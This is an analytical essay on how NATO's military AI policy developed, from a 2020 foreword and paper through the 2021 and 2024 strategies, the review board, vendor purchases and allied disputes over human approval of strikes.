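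Lanata thought NATO could start exploring AI before reaching the agreement. He told political leaders that ethical reflection was essential but "must not slow us down" in exploring AI and in research and development. He expected NATO to identify the ethical issues as it went along. This view has some merit, because Hill had shown that shared principles settle little until someone applies them to a particular use, and a trial with real users is a good way to find the hard cases.

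Others at the time gave the rules a more active role. NATO's own magazine, in an article published three weeks before the paper (NATO (2020)), described adopting new technologies and governing them responsibly as two "interrelated pillars" of the same work. *NATO leadership on ethical AI is key to future interoperability*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, goes further. It warns that unless NATO leads an effort to align its members' ethical principles, they may field AI systems that hinder joint operations. In that case, skipping the ethical discussion would not save an ally time overall, because its partners would later refuse to use what it had built.

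Lanata's advice is sound for research but risky for the wider adoption he wanted next, because his own method makes the two hard to separate. DevSecOps gives users unfinished software, and Gilli's working group noted that with AI the border between research and product blurs. Lanata could reply that he was talking only about research, and that the rules could wait until NATO was ready to use a tool. But once a trial has become routine in one country's headquarters, its allies are discussing a tool that is already in use.

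Zoe Stanley-Lockman, who co-wrote the paper, took up the subject eight months later in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021). She wrote that since the Pentagon had adopted its principles in February 2020, attention had moved to putting them into practice, including in its work with allies. She argued that the United States had to understand how other countries dealt with the same issues before it could lead on responsible military AI. She treats ethics as part of cooperating with allies, while Lanata saw it as a possible source of delay, though the two views do not directly contradict each other.

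Lynch's experience supports her approach. The allies adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021, but in 2026 he was still asking for common rules on training, documentation and confidence. He said the path to an advantage in allied intelligence "runs primarily through governance". An official in charge of policy might be expected to think so, but the canopy example supports him, because that commander needed a one-page record of the training data rather than a faster or more powerful model.

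## How the advice compares with NATO's 2021 AI strategy and later practice

NATO was already working on AI policy when Gilli and colleagues published their paper. According to a 2021 NATO account, allied leaders meeting in London in December 2019 had chosen AI as one of seven new technologies to concentrate on. By October 2020, according to CEPA, NATO's Deputy Secretary General, Mircea Geoană, was promoting a "transatlantic community" of countries that would cooperate on AI.

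### What NATO was preparing in November 2020

The clearest account of this work is an article of 24 November 2020 in the alliance's magazine, *NATO Review*, by Edward Hunter Christie, then deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit. Christie treats skilled specialists and computing equipment as AI's factors of production, and data as its main input. He rejects the popular comparison between data and oil, because one set of data can't replace another the way oil from one field can often replace oil from another. Ten thousand pictures of tanks, for example, won't help a program that has to find submarines.

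Christie adds that people, equipment and data are "far more complements than they are substitutes", so an armed force has to invest heavily in all three. Andrea Gilli had made nearly the same argument in February 2019. The distinction is standard in economics, so Christie may have reached the argument independently.

On ethics, Christie thought that work on adopting AI and work on using it responsibly would help each other. For example, if the allies agree that operators must be able to switch off a drone that behaves unexpectedly, engineers have to decide what counts as unexpected and what the drone should do if jamming blocks the signal to switch off. In doing so, they find where the principle is too vague, and the allies can make it more precise. Christie expected NATO's long experience of writing technical standards to help with this.

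He also wanted NATO to take account of risk when it set priorities. He placed a middle category, "mission support", between office software and combat systems, for uses such as maintenance and some intelligence work. He took these categories from a 2019 report by RAND, an American research institute. Gilli's working group of November 2020 used similar terms, so NATO's staff and the College's researchers were evidently drawing on the same literature.

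### The strategy of October 2021

NATO's defence ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, as NATO (2021) announced. The full text is not public, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but NATO published a summary. It has four aims:

- to lead by example in the responsible development and use of military AI
- to speed up the adoption of AI and improve interoperability
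- to protect the allies' AI technology and their ability to innovate
- to guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups

In his foreword to the paper by Gilli and colleagues, General Lanata had proposed different aims, all concerned with performance. He wanted the strategy to help NATO "out-think, out-perform, and out-pace" its potential adversaries, improve decisions at every level of command, get more out of its most important capabilities, and become more agile. The ministers shared his wish for faster adoption but put responsible use first. The difference could be smaller than it looks, because a public summary may give ethics more space than the full strategy does.

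Under the strategy, the allies committed themselves to six principles of responsible use, which apply to every kind of AI and at every stage of a system's life:

- Lawfulness: they will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
- Responsibility and accountability: people will use appropriate judgement and care, and it will be clear which humans are responsible.
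- Explainability and traceability: people will be able to understand and review an application to an appropriate degree.
- Reliability: each application will have a well-defined use, and NATO or its members will test it for that use throughout its life.
- Governability: operators will be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users will take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data.

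Three of the six principles depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which let thirty governments with different laws sign the same text. They leave existing national obligations untouched, and the summary calls all six a "baseline" for the allies. Allies that want a person to approve every strike and those that accept less supervision can both say they comply.

Much of the wording of NATO's principles came from the Pentagon. The principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020 include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "explicit, well-defined uses". They also call for the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate" a system that does not behave as intended. Christie described governability in almost the same words in November 2020, and NATO's governability principle uses them too.

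### Did the paper influence the strategy?

The table compares the advice in the paper and its foreword with what NATO was already doing and with the public summary of the strategy.

| Advice, and who gave it | Already under way in 2020? | In the 2021 summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the "3S" approach to adoption (the paper) | Yes. ACT had a similar motto and a working laboratory. | Loosely. The allies plan use cases and new programmes, but set out no sequence of steps. |
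| Protect and nurture innovators (the paper) | Yes. ACT had an Innovation Branch. | No. |
| Start with mature commercial AI (Lanata) | Unclear. Lanata presents it as a next step. | In part. The allies accept that the private sector leads and plan to work with it. |
| Spread DevSecOps through NATO (Lanata) | Yes. ACT was working on it with NATO's communications agency. | No. |
| Build up technology and talent (Lanata) | In part. Christie was calling for the same investments. | Yes. |
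| Spend more on innovation (Lanata) | ACT had asked for this many times. | No amount appears. |
| Give people a suitable role in each decision (Lanata) | Yes. Some allies had national principles. | Yes, under responsibility and governability. |
| Don't let ethics slow research (Lanata) | No. Christie wanted the two to advance together. | No. |

ACT was already doing both things the paper certainly advised, and neither clearly appears in the strategy. The paper and the strategy are most alike on talent and on the human role in decisions, but there the strategy could just as well have drawn on Christie's article or on national principles. A distinctive phrase would be better evidence of influence. The Pentagon's phrases are easy to find in NATO's principles, but neither "NATO-mation" nor "3S" appears in the summaries of the 2021 strategy and its 2024 revision.

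Neither summary cites the paper or any other research, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence that officials ignored it. They may have used the paper in private discussions or in the unpublished text.

Zoe Stanley-Lockman, one of the paper's four authors, is the most direct personal link between the paper and the strategy. Days after the ministers' decision, she and Christie published an article in *NATO Review* explaining the strategy. It is unclear what position she held at NATO at the time or whether she had helped to draft the strategy. Even if she had, she could have drawn on work other than the paper. Her brief on how allies approach responsible military AI, published that August, is closer to the subject of the six principles than anything in Lanata's foreword.

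The paper therefore probably helped ACT argue for things it already wanted, which is how Lanata said he would use it. There is little sign that it changed the allies' decisions.

### The Review Board and the revised strategy

The allies set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) describes it as a "forum for Allies" and the focal point of NATO's work on responsible AI. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said the board gives guidance, sets limits and helps the allies exchange information, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*.

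The 2021 principles allow NATO, its members or both to check and certify AI systems, so the Board is not the only body that decides what is safe. If one ally tests a target-recognition program in summer and another tests it in snow, both can certify it as reliable, but their certificates cover different conditions. A common test would solve this problem, but governments would have to accept results from outside their own ministries.

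In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, NATO was planning to update the strategy, according to *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023). In its summary of the revised 2024 strategy, NATO distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from new models that can do many complex ones. NATO also says it should use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible" where they apply.

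In 2024 the allies kept all six principles and the four aims of the 2021 strategy, with small changes. They had offered "proposals" for uses of AI in 2021, and now they promised to deliver them. They also wanted a network of test centres, and added concerns about energy use, a possible shortage of good public training data, and AI-made disinformation during elections.

The most important change for interoperability may be the plan to use the NATO Defence Planning Process, through which the alliance sets targets for the forces and equipment that each member should provide. The allies agreed to take "measurable steps" to put AI into suitable capabilities through commitments in this process. NATO can check a country's progress more easily against a specific target, such as one for its air defence units, than against a general promise to adopt AI, although it still can't force the government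 to meet the target.

### Buying, renting and building AI

In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for the alliance's operational headquarters. NATO said the purchase took only six months from the statement of requirements. The system brings data together and helps commanders plan and choose targets.

Lanata had asked for this kind of speed and for mature products, and the purchase shows that NATO could manage both. But instead of starting small, NATO went straight to a system for running military operations, relying on the American armed forces' years of experience with Maven. That experience lowered the technical risk, but NATO couldn't learn from it how the system would work with 32 countries' data and rules.

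NATO's general policy is now to buy before building. In the Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026, NATO (2026) says that it and its members should first try to obtain digital tools as services from companies or allies. If that is impossible, NATO should adopt something that it or a member already owns, then look for a finished product to buy, and build something new only as a last resort. The strategy also supports "fail fast, learn faster" trials, early contact with users and agile methods. In these respects it is closer to Lanata's programme than the 2021 summary was, but agile methods were so common by then that the similarity is weak evidence of his influence.

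A drawback of this order of preference is that a service, though it needs less work from NATO, leaves the supplier in control of updates and access, which matters after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. One of the strategy's objectives is to reduce dependence on single vendors, so officials will sometimes have to choose between the quickest option and the one that is easiest to leave. Under the policy, Allied Command Transformation would now presumably have to show that no ally or company could supply a good enough alternative to the staff assistants it is developing, such as AIDA.

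In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, the allies' leaders said they were developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud", which would give allied forces shared computing services, and "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration doesn't name the models, but OpenAI reported on 17 November 2026, in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, that it works with NATO's communications agency to provide its advanced cybersecurity models to NATO's core institutions. It says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, tokens being the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The count includes repeated readings of the same file, so it shows heavy use but not how many weaknesses NATO has fixed.

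Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO personnel also built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. Agents are programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves. They are hard to fit into the 2021 principles, because reliability requires a well-defined use, but an agent is useful partly because it can decide how to do a job. A unit could define the job narrowly and limit which systems the agent may access, but each limit removes some of the benefit.

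More money is available than in 2020. Dylan Browne, who runs the communications agency, said at a conference in İzmir in November 2026 that it planned €2.7 billion of business opportunities over two years, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026). That total covers cybersecurity, cloud computing, command systems and space as well as AI, so it does not show how much is for AI alone.

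NATO has also turned to communications networks, one of the complements to AI that Gilli emphasised in December 2020. Almost six years later, on 18 November 2026, the alliance released its first common strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite communications, which links these networks to AI-based command (NATO, 2026). NATO's members still have to build the networks.

### Sharing data between 32 countries

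Under the Alliance Digital Strategy, the rules are advisory for members until they join a shared network for political consultation or a NATO-led operation, when the rules become mandatory. This is a clever way to get common standards from governments that NATO can't command, but a country that puts off the work until a crisis may find that its software needs months of changes. NATO therefore also expects forces that members assign to its plans to follow the standards in advance.

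The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026) argues that NATO's main problem on its eastern flank is not a shortage of sensors. It recommends shared cloud infrastructure for intelligence and surveillance that would let each ally keep ownership of its data. A radar's owner, for example, could decide who sees its data without sending a copy to a central store. It also warns that governments may spend their rising defence budgets on old platforms and habits, which would make fragmentation worse. This fits Gilli's argument about drones and analysts.

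Even with access to the data, NATO will still have to decide which AI model to trust. Major General Lynch, who raised the problem of conflicting models in May 2026, told the same conference that NATO needed one common AI model and interface for its national and commercial partners, according to Defense News. A common model would remove contradictions between national models, but all the allies would share its errors. If an enemy found a camouflage pattern that fooled it, the allies would have no second model to check its results against. Using several models, with common rules for documenting them, would be safer, though it would mean more work for the officers who use them.

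Allies may also disagree about how to act even when their systems work together. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely made its members' autonomous systems able to work together but has not decided whose rules govern a lethal action. Lynch's account of the workarounds that allies still use to share commercial data suggests that the first claim overstates NATO's progress, but the 2021 principles do leave open whose rules apply.

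Suppose two allies share a system that spots an enemy rocket launcher about 20 seconds before it fires. The first country lets software order the strike, while the second requires an officer to approve each target, which takes 30 seconds. If the allies follow the second country's rule, the strike comes too late, but if they follow the first country's rule, the second country takes part in an attack that its own rules forbid. Both governments can claim "appropriate" human involvement under NATO's principles.

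Oktenli wants each country to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before joining such a system. The software could then assign the launcher to the first country's weapons and keep the second country's out of the attack. This would be much better than discovering during a battle that the thresholds differ. But the second country's radar may have found the launcher, and its government would still have to decide whether supplying the location counts as taking part.

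These differences may be growing. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, says that the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. It cites a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military use of the most advanced models, and a new Pentagon AI strategy with similar goals. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would continue to comply with the agreed principles. *Europeanising NATO* calls for Europe to build its own AI industry, and stressing the gap helps that case, but it also reports that adoption among the European allies is uneven.

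NATO has kept the principles, though its wording has changed slightly. The allies undertook in the 2021 and 2024 texts to use AI "in accordance with" the principles, but in the Alliance Digital Strategy they agreed to speed up its use "with consideration for" them. One phrase is weak evidence of a retreat, especially as the same document lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among NATO's priorities. American policy matters more, because the Pentagon supplied much of the principles' wording and American companies supply both Maven and the OpenAI models. If the US government now interprets "appropriate" more loosely than its allies do, the Europeans will have to check whether the systems they buy meet their own rules.
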